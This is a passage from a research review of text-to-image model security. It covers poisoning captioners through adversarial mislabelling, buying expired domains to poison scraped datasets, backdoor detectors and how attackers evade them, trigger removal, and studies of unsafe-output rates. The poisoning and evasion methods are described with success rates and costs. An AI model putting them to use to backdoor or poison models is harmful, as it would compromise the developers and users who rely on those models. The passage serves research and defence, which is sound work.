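Machine-written captions create a different weakness. In *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling*, Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) examined how developers captioned the training images for 13 popular image models. Developers had published enough information to tell for ten of them. Every documented model since DALL·E 3 in 2023 used captions written by a vision-language model, which takes in an image and writes text about it. Most developers used a public vision-language model, but OpenAI and Google used their own.

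A captioner corrects ordinary dirty-label poison, because it ignores the false caption and writes an accurate one. Wu and colleagues made the captioner itself produce the false caption. Their formula has the same form as Nightshade's:

minimise distance(φ(x + δ), φ(t))

Here φ is the captioner's feature extractor. If x shows a statue and t shows a cat, a person still sees a statue in the altered picture, but the captioner describes a cat. The image model then learns from this picture and caption that cats look like statues.

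Three public captioners mislabelled 71% to 93% of the altered pictures. Wu and colleagues then used mislabelled pictures to poison 25 concepts at once, with 125 pictures for each. After training, a classifier failed to recognise the right concept in 95% of pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.1, 94% from SDXL and 99% from FLUX. The rate for a clean Stable Diffusion 2.1 was 9%. With only 25 poisoned pictures per concept, the rate for Stable Diffusion 2.1 was 58%.

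These rates come from heavily poisoned data. The 3,125 poisoned pictures made up a quarter of the 12,500 pairs used for the additional training. In a test closer to real development, Wu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 from scratch on about 500,000 pairs, with 500 poisoned pictures per concept. The failure rate was 97%, but poisoned pictures still made up about 2.5% of the data, and the team had the resources for only one such run.

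Simple defences work until the attacker prepares for them. The table shows how often the captioner mislabelled altered pictures when the developer processed a copy of each one first.

| Processing before captioning | Basic attack | Attack adapted to JPEG compression |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 0% | 89% |
| Blur | 11% | 42% |
| Random noise | 26% | 63% |

Checking whether each picture matches its new caption had a similar weakness. This filter removed all of the basic poison but only 6% of the adapted poison, at a setting that also discarded 5% of clean pairs. The adapted attack assumes that the attacker knows which defences the developer uses.

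Cleaning each picture with a diffusion model before captioning, a more thorough method, cut mislabelling by the adapted attack to 1.7%. However, it made good and bad data harder to tell apart and worsened the captions so much that a normal quality filter would have discarded over a quarter of the training set. Cleaning 50,000 pictures also took more than 26 days on one graphics processor. Choosing at random among captions from three captioners, with better matches favoured, reduced mislabelling to 38%, but the poisoned concepts still failed in 60% of pictures.

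Attackers can fool a captioner without having a copy of it. Wu and colleagues made pictures to fool eight public image encoders, then submitted them to commercial captioning services. Microsoft's service mislabelled 42% of them and Google's 45%. An attacker can check each picture with about five queries and keep those that work. 1,000 captions cost $0.60 from Microsoft and $1.50 from Google. Training on the successful pictures made the chosen concepts fail in 82% of cases for Microsoft and 73% for Google. Microsoft replied that the work had no security impact. That seems too dismissive for a service whose captions may end up in training sets, although the study does not show that any developer has trained on such pictures.

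### Getting into a training set

The attacks require very different kinds of access.

| Attack | What the attacker must control | What the attacker must know |
|---|---|---|
| Nightshade | Some pictures, with accurate captions | Features of the image model, or of a similar one |
| BadT2I | The training process and its data | The model's weights |
| Clean-label backdoor | Some pictures and the exact wording of their captions | An image encoder like the victim's |
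| Adversarial mislabelling | Some pictures | The captioner, or enough similar encoders |

Web-scraped data is the easiest for attackers to reach, since anyone can post a picture. Attackers can also replace pictures that developers have already selected. Some large collections are lists of web addresses and captions, and a domain's new owner can change the pictures at its addresses. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) found that an attacker could buy suitable domains from a list of 400 million pictures for a total of $1,000. In a local simulation, replacing 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025% of the list, changed how a CLIP model classified a chosen picture in 60% of attempts. This is strong evidence that attackers can tamper with training data, but CLIP recognises pictures and does not generate them. An attacker also cannot tell which pictures a developer will filter out or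 whether the developer's model resembles the one used to prepare the poison. Wu and colleagues, some of whom also developed Nightshade, expect clean-label poison made for one model to have little effect on others.

Licensed collections are harder to poison because contributors usually have accounts and contracts, and a library can trace a suspicious batch to its source. But checking the pictures by eye would not be enough, since the poisoning changes are almost invisible. A dishonest contributor could do the most damage with a rare subject, because a few hundred pictures might be most of what the library has on it.

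Developers who train on synthetic data avoid using strangers' pictures, but they depend on the model that generated the data. Al Nahian (2026), in *Unleashing Stealthy Backdoor Pandemic by Infecting a Single Diffusion Model*, describes an infected image generator that passes a backdoor to other models trained on its output, with no further action by the attacker. Machine-written captions are synthetic data too, even when the pictures come from a trusted library. Attackers can also exploit the human ratings that some developers use to adjust a finished model to people's preferences. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) presents an attack on that stage, which developers would miss if they checked only the original pictures and captions.

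## Detecting and removing backdoors

Researchers had developed many ways to find backdoors in image classifiers, which assign a picture a label such as "stop sign", before they turned to image generators. Most of these methods work poorly on generators, because a backdoor in a generator can do much more than switch one label for another.

### Why defences for classifiers don't carry over

In a backdoored classifier, the trigger usually decides the label by itself. If a sticker on a stop sign makes the model output "speed limit", it will keep doing so when the rest of the picture changes. A defender can therefore alter an input in several ways and check whether the label stays suspiciously constant. Zhai, Li and colleagues, in *Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation Variation*, call the assumption behind this test "trigger dominance".

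The assumption that the rest of the prompt has no effect on the image once a backdoor is triggered holds only if the backdoor replaces the whole picture. If it only turns a dog into a cat, other details, such as the beach, the ball and the weather, still follow the prompt, and changing those words changes the picture as usual.

UFID, an early backdoor detector for image generators, generates pictures from several variations of a prompt and raises an alarm if they are too alike. It can miss backdoors that change only part of the picture. *BlackMirror* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured the average similarity of the pictures with and without the trigger. For the attack from *Rickrolling the Artist*, which replaces the whole picture, the similarity was 0.93 with the trigger and 0.80 without it. For the BadT2I backdoor that turns a dog into a cat, it was 0.757 with the trigger and 0.748 without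 it, a gap too small to be useful.

Studies of detectors often report AUROC, the probability that a random prompt with a trigger gets a higher suspicion score than a random clean prompt. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 100%, and guessing gives 50%.

### T2IShield: words that look at the same places

*T2IShield* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) looks for traces of a backdoor in cross-attention maps, which show how strongly each token in the prompt is linked to each region of the picture. Normally, "dog" is linked to one region and "umbrella" to another. When a trigger determines what the picture shows, the maps for all the tokens start to look alike.

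T2IShield averages each token's map over the 50 denoising steps and then calculates

F = (1/L) · Σᵢ ‖Mᵢ − M̄‖

where Mᵢ is the map for token i, M̄ is the average map and L is the number of tokens. Suppose a picture has two patches and a prompt has two tokens. If the maps are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the average is (0.5, 0.5) and F is about 0.71. If a trigger pulls them together to (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), F falls to about 0.14. A value below a set threshold raises an alarm. A second version looks at how the maps vary together and uses a classifier trained on 3,000 clean and 3,000 triggered prompts.

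The defender needs the model's weights. The check takes about a hundredth of a second, but it runs only after the model has finished all the denoising steps.

Wang and colleagues tested T2IShield on two attacks. The simpler of its two versions caught 97.8% of triggered prompts from *Rickrolling the Artist*, and 92.5% of its alarms were correct. For VillanDiffusion, which trains a backdoor into the image generator, it caught 95.8%, but only 66.1% of its alarms were correct, even though half of the test prompts contained a trigger. The second version raised the share of correct alarms to about 80%.

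The method does much worse when a backdoor changes only part of the picture. In *BackdoorDM*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) plotted the maps for EvilEdit, which swaps one object, and found that the tokens still had clearly different maps. Attackers can also avoid a conspicuous trigger word by using a sentence structure as the trigger, as in the IBA attack that Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested in *Scaling Exposes the Trigger*. Against IBA, the simpler version of T2IShield had an AUROC of 40.9%. The other version had an AUROC of 5.5%, which means that triggered prompts nearly always looked less suspicious than clean ones. Reversing that version's verdicts would work well against IBA, but a defender who doesn't know the attack has no reason to do that.

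### NaviT2I: one word that moves too many neurons

Zhai and colleagues presented their own detector, NaviT2I, at the computer vision conference ICCV in 2025. It blanks out the words of a prompt one at a time, skipping very common words such as "the", and measures how much the activations inside the image generator change. Removing an important word naturally changes more than removing a minor one, so NaviT2I divides by the distance the text embedding moved:

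Vₖ = (change in activations without word k) / (change in embedding without word k)

The suspicion score is the largest V divided by the average of the others, leaving out the top quarter. If four words have values of 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 5.0, the score is 5.0/1.0 = 5. If the last value were 1.4 instead of 5.0, the score would be 1.4.

NaviT2I runs only the first denoising step for each version of the prompt, because the prompt has the most influence early in generation. Zhai and colleagues tested this by switching between a triggered and a clean prompt partway through. The finished picture followed whichever prompt came first, even when that prompt guided fewer steps. A NaviT2I check took 1.2 seconds on average, compared with 7.5 for T2IShield and 33 for UFID.

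To use NaviT2I, the defender again needs the model's weights, along with some clean prompts for setting the detection threshold. Across eight attack settings on Stable Diffusion 1.4, NaviT2I's average AUROC was 96.3%, compared with 78.0% for the better version of T2IShield. NaviT2I classified 89.3% of prompts correctly on average, but only 71.7% against the EvilEdit attack.

Zhai and colleagues give no false-alarm rate in their main results, but one can be estimated from their threshold, which they set 1.2 standard deviations above the average score of clean prompts. If those scores follow a bell curve, about 11.5% of clean prompts will exceed the threshold, close to the 9.3% that Li, Xu and colleagues measured when they compared NaviT2I with BlackMirror.

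NaviT2I looks for a single word that stands out, so it is less effective when the trigger is a whole sentence, and its AUROC then fell to 89.7%. Zhai and colleagues also tried to train a backdoor that responds to Bible-like prose, but it worked in only 28.5% of cases and was activated by mistake in 16.3%. They took this as a sign that such triggers are hard to build into the diffusion process. IBA avoids that difficulty by altering the text encoder, and *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* reports an AUROC of 54.9% for NaviT2I against it, barely better than guessing. Semantic triggers, which consist of a whole scene, might also be hard to detect because no single word stands out.

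### BlackMirror: departures from the prompt that won't go away

Customers of an online image service have no access to the model's weights or activations, but BlackMirror, presented at CVPR 2026, requires only prompts and the resulting images to detect backdoors.

Suppose a user asks for a dog under an umbrella and gets a cat under an umbrella, with a tree behind it. BlackMirror uses a language model to list the objects in the prompt and a vision-language model to list those in the picture. It runs the vision-language model several times and keeps only the objects that appear in at least half of the lists. The umbrella is in both the prompt and the picture, so BlackMirror treats it as safe. The cat and the tree are unexpected, and the dog is missing.

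Image models often add things the user didn't request, so these differences are weak evidence of a backdoor. BlackMirror therefore removes safe objects from the prompt, here the umbrella, and generates five new pictures. The vision-language model answers a yes/no question about each suspicious object in each picture. A backdoor is the likely cause if a cat appears in all five, but if the tree appears in only three, the model probably just tends to add trees. Separate questions cover unexpected styles and pasted-in patches.

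Li and colleagues tested BlackMirror on eight attack settings in Stable Diffusion 1.5, with triggers in half of the prompts. The table gives the averages from their comparison.

| Detector | Access needed | Triggered prompts caught | Clean prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| T2IShield | Weights | 43.2% | 45.3% |
| NaviT2I | Weights | 84.8% | 9.3% |
| UFID | Pictures only | 79.6% | 48.8% |
| BlackMirror | Pictures only | 95.4% | 15.1% |

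BlackMirror detected the most backdoors, but NaviT2I raised fewer false alarms. BlackMirror's false-alarm rate ranged from 0% to 28%, depending on the attack. Without the second round of pictures, that rate averaged 93%, but the second round is also why each check takes about 25 seconds.

An attacker can evade BlackMirror by choosing a target close to what the user asked for. When a backdoor turned motorbikes into bikes, BlackMirror caught only 52% of triggered prompts, perhaps because the language model treats closely related objects as the same. A backdoor that makes "cola" produce Pepsi would probably go undetected, since the picture does show cola.

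### Newer detectors and conflicting results

Several newer detectors compare a prompt's behaviour with what is normal for clean prompts. *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* describes SET, which weakens and strengthens attention during the first five denoising steps and measures how the model reacts. Its AUROC against IBA was 92.9%, far above NaviT2I's, but with its automatic threshold it classified only 64.9% of those prompts correctly. The suspicion scores are therefore informative, but a defender who has never seen the attack may not know what threshold to set.

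In *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to predict how attention, the latent and the predicted noise normally change from one step to the next. Their detector, NDDL, flags a prompt when the prediction errors are large. It classified 96.8% to 99% of prompts correctly for five attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.5, and 91.2% for one attack on Stable Diffusion 3.5. It was not tested on IBA.

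These scores need some caution, because results for the same detector and attack vary widely between studies. The table shows AUROC against EvilEdit.

| Study | T2IShield | NaviT2I | UFID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhai and colleagues | 57.8% | 85.5% | 42.7% |
| *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* | 45.0% | 70.8% | 49.0% |
| *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics* | 85.8% | 95.5% | 62.2% |

The last study used a slightly newer model and prompts from real users instead of photo captions. The other two used the same model and the same collection of captions, but Zhai and colleagues kept only prompts on which the backdoor worked, which may have made detection easier. A difference of a few points between detectors from different papers is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

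### The BackdoorDM benchmark

Lin and colleagues built BackdoorDM to compare attacks and defences under the same conditions. It includes nine attack methods and four defences, although two of the defences apply only to diffusion models that work without a prompt.

Earlier studies often trained a separate classifier for each target. BackdoorDM instead has GPT-4o answer questions about each picture. For "three black dogs running on the beach", the questions are whether the picture shows a dog, whether there are three, whether they are black and whether there is a beach. If two of the four answers are yes, the picture scores 50%. On clean prompts, the score measures whether the model still works. On triggered prompts, GPT-4o checks separately whether the attacker's target appears and how much of the rest of the prompt the picture still matches.

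| Attack that turns a dog into a cat | Target appeared | Rest of the prompt survived |
|---|---|---|
| *Rickrolling the Artist*, whole picture | 96.8% | 5.5% |
| Personalisation, new token | 88.7% | 30.3% |
| EvilEdit | 61.1% | 85.3% |
| BadT2I | 40.3% | 82.2% |

No attack did well on both measures. The last column also helps explain the detection results. The attack from *Rickrolling the Artist* destroys nearly everything else in the picture, a kind of disturbance that T2IShield and UFID can detect. EvilEdit leaves most of the prompt intact and is much harder to detect.

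Adding something to an image was easier than replacing something in it. BadT2I succeeded in 99.6% of cases with a pasted-in patch and 91.3% with a black-and-white style. An attack that mislabels training pictures without changing the training process produced its target in only 34.1% of cases, and it left the model nearly useless on clean prompts. Lin and colleagues think that attack looked better in earlier tests because they used very simple prompts.

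They found the defences limited and describe removing backdoors from diffusion models as an open challenge.

### Finding the trigger and silencing it

Most removal methods work only if the trigger is known. T2IShield finds it by cutting a suspicious prompt in half and generating a picture from each half. The half that still produces the attacker's picture must contain the trigger, so the program halves it again. A prompt of 16 tokens needs four rounds. The search works only if the backdoor determines most of the picture. NDDL instead replaces each word with one that carries little meaning and checks whether the suspicion score falls. It identified every trigger token in 89% to 99% of prompts, depending on the kind of trigger.

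Wang and colleagues then edited the model so that it would treat the trigger as an empty prompt. They tried two concept-editing methods on 16 triggers: ReFACT, which changes the text encoder, and UCE, which changes the cross-attention layers of the image generator. To see whether the pictures had recovered, they also measured the pictures' similarity to those made from the same prompts without the trigger.

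| Model | Attack success | Similarity to the normal picture |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 97% | 0.52 |
| After UCE | 20% | 0.53 |
| After ReFACT | 1% | 0.85 |

UCE stopped most of the attacks but did not restore the image the user had requested. Judged by attack success alone, it would have looked like a reasonable repair. Wang and colleagues suggest that a meaningless trigger, such as a stray character, is easier to isolate in the text encoder than in cross-attention.

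BackdoorDM reports a much worse result for T2IShield's removal step. The step reduced attack success to zero for all five object-replacement attacks, but accuracy on clean prompts, as judged by GPT-4o, also fell to zero, from between 71% and 84%. Such a uniform failure may point to a problem with the settings or the implementation. The result therefore doesn't prove that the method always destroys a model, but it does show that a perfect score against the attack can be misleading.

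Even a clean edit disables only the trigger that the defender found. One encoder can hold dozens of backdoors, and a semantic trigger can be worded in many ways. Disabling a trigger also may not repair the damage a backdoor can do to prompts without a trigger. Wang and colleagues' similarity measure would miss such damage because it covers only prompts that contained the trigger.

A defender can also leave the model unchanged and disrupt the trigger by rewording every prompt, for example with synonyms or a translation into Spanish. In BackdoorDM, synonyms reduced the success of the personalisation attack from 88.7% to 40.0%, but EvilEdit still succeeded in 45.0% of cases, and BadT2I's success rose from 40.3% to 83.3%. BadT2I survived because synonyms leave its invisible trigger character in place, but this does not explain why it became stronger. Accuracy on clean prompts hardly changed in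 these tests, whereas *Trigger without Trace* (2025) reports that rewording greatly reduces the quality of ordinary pictures.

### Why most alarms would be false

Detection studies usually put a trigger in half of their prompts. On a real service, triggers would presumably be very rare, so a larger share of alarms would be false.

Consider a hypothetical service where one prompt in 10,000 contains a trigger. Its detector catches 95% of triggered prompts and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. Among a million prompts, 100 contain a trigger, and the detector catches 95 of them. It also flags 5% of the other 999,900, or 49,995. The share of alarms that are real is

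95 / (95 + 49,995) ≈ 0.0019

or about one in 500. With BlackMirror's measured rates, it would be about one in 1,600. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector could flag only about one clean prompt in 10,000. The average rates in the BlackMirror comparison were all far higher. BlackMirror and UFID each flagged no clean prompts in the test of one attack, but those tests used at most about 100 clean prompts, too few to establish a rate that low.

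An operator who refused every flagged prompt would turn away about 50,000 harmless requests to stop 95 attacks. Alarms are more useful as evidence of whether the model has a backdoor. False alarms should be scattered over many different words, while real ones repeatedly involve the same trigger. If 60 flagged prompts all contain the same Cyrillic letter, the operator has good reason to investigate.

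Someone testing a model before use can write the prompts instead of waiting for rare triggers to arrive, and can repeat any test that raises an alarm. But all of these detectors examine a prompt, so they can expose a backdoor only if the tester includes its trigger. At NaviT2I's 1.2 seconds per prompt, a single graphics card would take about two days to try each of the 149,186 characters in Unicode 15 once, and almost a century to try every ordered pair from a vocabulary of 50,000 words. A check before use is therefore realistic for single characters and common words, but not for phrases like "beautiful cat", let alone sentence structures.

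### Checksums, signatures and trusted sources

Comparing file hashes, or checksums, is an ordinary software security check that takes less computation than searching for triggers. With a modern hash function, changing even one weight changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly build a tampered file with the same hash as the original. A user who downloads a text encoder can calculate its hash in seconds and compare it with the one the developer published. False alarms are practically impossible unless the download is damaged or the user compares the wrong version.

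The published hash has to come from somewhere the attacker doesn't control. If a fake download page offers both a tampered encoder and its hash, the two will match. A digital signature reduces this problem. The developer signs the file with a secret key, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key. The user still has to get the right public key, but can then use it for every later release.

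Both measures show that a file is the one its publisher released, not that the model is safe, so they help only if the backdoor was added after release.

| Where the backdoor got in | Would a checksum or signature reveal it? |
|---|---|
| Altered copy of an official encoder or generator | Yes, if the user has the genuine hash or key |
| Adapter from an unknown uploader | No, the file is exactly what the uploader published |
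| Adapter merged from several others | No, merging creates a new file with a new hash |
| Training by a dishonest contractor or developer | No, the official file contains the backdoor |
| Poisoned training data | No, for the same reason |

Comparing a file's checksum with that of the genuine file would expose an altered encoder downloaded from a look-alike web address, which is the original scenario in *Rickrolling the Artist*. It would also reveal an official generator altered with EvilEdit, an attack that detectors struggle to find. Repair is then simple, because the user can delete the altered file and download the genuine one instead of editing out a trigger.

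Adapters are harder to protect, because most come from hobbyists and there is often no official version to compare them with. A signature could at least tie an adapter to a lasting identity, so that a site could remove everything from an uploader caught uploading a poisoned file. Choosing well-known sources also helps, but a reputable uploader may have unknowingly merged in someone else's poisoned file. Users still depend on detectors for these files and for official models with poisoned training data. If the suspect model is a modified version of a trusted one, they can also run flagged prompts through the original and compare the pictures.

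## Whether better images have meant less safe models

A model with no backdoor can still draw harmful pictures when a user asks for them. The complaint that safety lagged behind image quality can mean that models became less safe as their pictures improved, or that a developer has to give up some quality to make a model safer. The first could be true without the second, for example if developers skipped precautions that would have barely reduced image quality.

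### Unsafe pictures from 17 open models

Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, tested 17 open-weight models released between October 2022 and early 2026. The share of unsafe pictures rose by about 6 percentage points a year, or roughly 20 points over the period. The trend has many exceptions. The rank correlation between release date and unsafe share was 0.58 (p = 0.015), where 0 would mean no trend and 1 would mean that every model was less safe than all its predecessors.

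Of the test's 10,000 prompts, 9,000 were meant to produce one of nine kinds of harmful content. Many came from sites such as Civitai, so they reflect what some people type, but an ordinary user would see far fewer unsafe pictures. The trend was also measured with only one automatic judge, LlavaGuard. In another experiment in the same paper, four judges' estimates of the unsafe share of one model's pictures ranged from 9.2% to 19.3%.

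Friedrich and colleagues caution that the trend need not mean weaker safeguards. They argue that more capable and realistic models get higher unsafe rates anyway, and that developers' policies differ in what they forbid. Friedrich works at Black Forest Labs, which develops the FLUX models, so he isn't entirely disinterested. Rates of nudity stayed flat, while those of hate and self-harm rose most steeply, which would make sense if developers filtered sexual content and paid less attention to the rest.

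### Successive versions of Stable Diffusion

An earlier study, *Image-Perfect Imperfections* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2024), found the opposite trend in three versions of Stable Diffusion released within nine months of each other. Across 1,334 prompts, the average share of unsafe images fell from 0.209 in version 1.5 to 0.144 in version 2.1 and 0.113 in SDXL.

The improvement was in sexual content, which most of the prompts asked for. The developers of version 2.1 had removed some adult pictures from its training data. When two of the researchers looked through pictures generated from a broader set of prompts, they found violent, disturbing, hateful and political content at similar levels in all three versions. *Beyond the Safety Tax* (Meng, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern between versions 1.4 and 2.1. The unsafe share fell from 23% to 15% for sexual prompts, stayed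 at 27% for self-harm and rose from 23% to 25% for hate.

The two trends therefore conflict less than they seem to. Sexual content fell or stayed level in all three studies, and there is little sign of progress on anything else. Wu and colleagues' prompts gave most weight to sexual content, the one category that improved, whereas Friedrich and colleagues spread theirs evenly over nine categories.

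The size of the decline is uncertain, because the automatic checker agreed with human labels on only 80% of a sample. About 85% of that sample was safe, so a checker that labelled every picture safe would have agreed with them more often. But a second checker showed the same downward trend, so the decline is probably real.

Gender bias got worse across the same versions. Version 1.5 drew only one gender for two of ten occupations, and SDXL did so for eight. Better pictures were also harder to recognise as generated. A detector trained on pictures from version 1.5 caught 98.4% of that version's fakes but only 36.7% of SDXL's. Retraining largely solved the problem. After extra training on 500 SDXL pictures, a detector that also considers the prompt caught at least 96.6% of fakes from all three versions. Still, the risk grows directly out of image quality, and somebody has to update the detectors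 after each release.

### Safety through incapacity

A model can avoid drawing a harmful picture because it doesn't understand the request. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (Leng, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compared two diffusion models with five multimodal models, which handle language and pictures in a single system, with all external filters switched off. Each model drew ten pictures for each of 30 long, detailed prompts. The average share of unsafe pictures ranged from 0.300 (TokenFlow) to 0.613 (Janus Pro) among the multimodal models, compared with 0.280 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and 0.200 for its faster Turbo version.

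Leng and colleagues first suspected that the multimodal models were embellishing the prompts and making them more offensive. They asked three of the models to rephrase the prompts and measured the toxicity of the rephrased versions. Toxicity fell in every case, from 0.368 to between 0.117 and 0.247, so they dropped the idea.

Leng and colleagues found stronger evidence for their other explanation. They took 50 crudely worded prompts from the message board 4chan and counted damaged pictures, such as those with black patches or illegible text. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large produced damaged pictures 80.0% of the time and Turbo 66.0%, while no multimodal model exceeded 4.5%. The automatic judge labelled 99.4% of the damaged pictures as safe. When the researchers replaced the offensive words with harmless ones, the diffusion models failed about as often (75.5% and 66.5%), which showed that they were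 failing to process this kind of sentence rather than refusing forbidden content.

This is safety through incapacity: the model avoids the harmful picture only because it fails at the task, and it would fail at a similar harmless task too. The effect on a safety score can be large, because

unsafe share = share of intelligible pictures × unsafe share among those

Suppose that half of each model's intelligible pictures are unsafe. If 20% of one model's pictures are intelligible and 96% of the other's are, their scores are 0.10 and 0.48. The first model looks almost five times as safe only because it produces fewer intelligible pictures. The scores of 0.280 and 0.613 can't be corrected for this difference, because Leng and colleagues counted damaged pictures only for the 4chan prompts.

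A model that misunderstands a harmful prompt is safe in the narrow sense, since a garbled picture harms nobody. But this gives no security, because an attacker only has to find wording that the model understands. When Leng and colleagues translated the 30 long prompts into Chinese, both diffusion models scored zero, while Janus scored 0.183. The English originals had scored 0.280 on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, so an attacker could get around the language barrier with a translation tool. The protection also disappears as soon as the developer improves the model's understanding, and until then users with harmless requests get garbled pictures too.

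Selective incapacity is more valuable, because a model that never learned to draw one forbidden thing, but draws everything else well, might resist any rewording of the prompt. SDXL shows some signs of this. Of 21 sexually explicit prompts that Wu and colleagues checked by hand, 19 produced safe pictures that matched the request only in part. Another 29 prompts only implied sexual content, often through an artist's name, and all of them produced safe pictures that plausibly matched the request. SDXL's developers haven't disclosed how they trained it, so any explanation of these results is a guess.

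The gap between the two kinds of model is also less clear with a second judge. Janus scored 0.313, below both versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 (0.383 and 0.337) and another diffusion model, FLUX.1-schnell (0.350). This judge matched human judgments less often than the main one (73.5% compared with 89.2%), but its scores suggest that individual models differ more than the two designs do.

A judge can also rate poor images as unsafe. Friedrich and colleagues tracked a model during training. After 12,500 steps it produced only noise, none of which the judge rated unsafe. After 25,000 steps the unsafe share was 33.5%, perhaps because half-formed bodies look like injuries, and by 100,000 steps it had fallen to 15.6%. Comparisons between models of very different quality therefore partly measure how the judge rates poor images.

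### Faster models

Some of the historical trend may come from efforts to make models faster. Developers often train a "student" model to do in one to four denoising steps what its "teacher" does in dozens. Ziv and Sharif (2026), in *Haste Makes Waste?*, found that students were often less safe than their teachers and that running a model with fewer steps consistently raised the unsafe rate. But in Leng and colleagues' comparison, the Turbo model had a lower unsafe score than its teacher.

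Concept erasure also worked less well on the fast models, whether Ziv and Sharif applied it before or after the speed-up. One reason is that a small change to a fast model's weights or half-finished picture can drastically alter its next step. Another is that fast models have guidance built into their weights, which distorts the difference between "with the concept" and "without it" that erasure relies on. The weight changes from the speed-up and from erasure were mostly unrelated, so a direct conflict between them doesn't explain the problem.

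Ziv and Sharif therefore designed an erasure method to suit the way fast models learn. On FLUX Schnell it cut the unsafe rate to 0.046, compared with at least 0.161 for the older methods, and mostly preserved the quality of harmless pictures. So at least part of the conflict between speed and safety came from using erasure methods made for slower models.

### Filtering unsafe pictures from the training data

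Comparing released models can't show whether making a model safer must lower its image quality, because the models differ in too many ways. Friedrich and colleagues therefore trained the same model from scratch several times and changed only the training images. Their collection held 7.94 million generated images, of which LlavaGuard flagged 1.2% as unsafe. They removed the flagged images for one version and duplicated them for others. The table shows each model's results on 10,000 prompts, with quality scored on a separate set of ordinary captions.

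| Unsafe training pictures | Unsafe outputs, all prompts | Hostile prompts | Harmless prompts | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% | 18.3% | 1.2% | 28.1 | 0.261 |
| 1.2% | 20.6% | 22.8% | 0.9% | 27.9 | 0.260 |
| 5% | 25.5% | 28.2% | 1.0% | 28.0 | 0.261 |
| 9.6% | 26.4% | 29.2% | 0.5% | 27.7 | 0.260 |

More unsafe training pictures led to more unsafe outputs, but only for hostile prompts, so a developer who tested the model with ordinary requests would have seen no difference. Filtering made the model safer without measurably changing its FID or CLIP score, and it barely changed a third score, which was trained on human preferences.

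The proportion of unsafe pictures in the training data mattered more than their number. The same 96,000 unsafe pictures led to 20.6% unsafe outputs within the full collection, and to 26.2% when Friedrich and colleagues put them in a set of one million. Training for twice as long on data with 0.6% unsafe pictures hardly changed the result (18.4% and 18.8%). The kind of picture also mattered. Weapons made up 37.5% of the unsafe pictures but accounted for only 0.8 points of the 4-point increase between the first two rows of the table, while nudity made up 27.9% and accounted for 1.8 points.

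These numbers also vary by chance. Across 25 combinations of random seeds for training and generation, the fully filtered model averaged 17.7% and the unfiltered one 21.8%, but individual results for the filtered model ranged from 11.4% to 20.1%. The average difference of about four points is believable, but it could easily fail to show up in a single training run.

### The 16.6% that filtering doesn't remove

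The model with no flagged training pictures still produced unsafe pictures for 16.6% of the prompts. Unsafe pictures that LlavaGuard had missed explain little of this, because the rate fell only to 13.6% when Friedrich and colleagues retrained the model without any picture that even one of four judges had flagged. Generated training pictures do not explain it either, because training on 1.5 million filtered photographs and other pictures from the web led to a higher rate, 23.1%.

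The text encoder explains part of it. With SafeCLIP, a version of CLIP trained to ignore unsafe content, the rate fell to 9.6%. The rest probably comes from the image generator's ability to combine harmless things. A model that has separately learned to draw knives, red liquid and people lying down may be able to draw a stabbing without any violent training pictures. The failures were partly random. When Friedrich and colleagues ran 256 of the prompts 16 times each, 57% never produced an unsafe picture, 40% sometimes did and 2% always did.

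This floor undermines the claim by Friedrich and colleagues that 1.2% unsafe training pictures led to 20.6% unsafe outputs, "a 17-fold amplification". The model trained without any flagged pictures already produced 16.6% unsafe outputs, so the unsafe pictures added only about 4 points, or 3.3 points for each point of unsafe training data. The paper's method would give an amplification of less than threefold at 9.6% unsafe training pictures and an infinite one at 0%. The ratio also compares a share of the training data with a failure rate on mostly hostile prompts. On harmless prompts, the model trained on 1.2% unsafe pictures produced 0.9% unsafe outputs, a smaller share than in its training data.

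Two further experiments bear on whether better models are inherently less safe. Tripling the model's size made almost no difference to the unsafe rates, which were 16.3% with filtered data and 19.7% with unfiltered data. But the rates rose when Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned the models to make more attractive pictures, using about 3,000 beautiful images that the four judges had all rated safe. The fully filtered model's rate rose from 16.6% to 25.3%, and that of the model with 9.6% unsafe data rose from 26.4% to 32.2%. They suggest that this training makes a model more capable and realistic in general, including at drawing unsafe scenes. If so, a developer can lose most of the benefit of filtering by later fine-tuning the model on attractive pictures, even if all of them are safe.

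### Details that the common scores miss

The finding that filtering does not reduce image quality depends on how quality is measured. Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, argue that FID and CLIP score are too coarse. For example, a picture with two vases instead of three can still look realistic and match the prompt fairly well overall. They used a test called TIFA, in which a vision-language model looks at the pictures and answers more than 25,000 questions about objects, colours, numbers and positions, generated from about 4,000 prompts. The table shows results for Stable Diffusion 1.4 with several safety methods. Attack success is the average over five sets of sexual prompts, most of them disguised by attacks.

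| Method | Attack success | TIFA | CLIP score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.6% | 76.3 | 26.5 | 17.23 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 59.8% | 73.9 | 25.5 | 21.85 |
| SafeCLIP | 38.1% | 60.1 | 22.3 | 33.40 |
| RECE | 18.1% | 74.8 | 26.0 | 17.51 |
| MACE | 7.4% | 62.6 | 23.8 | 24.87 |
| DES | 1.0% | 71.6 | 25.5 | 16.23 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.4% | 63.1 | 23.9 | 20.67 |
| SAGE | 1.2% | 75.4 | 26.4 | 15.93 |

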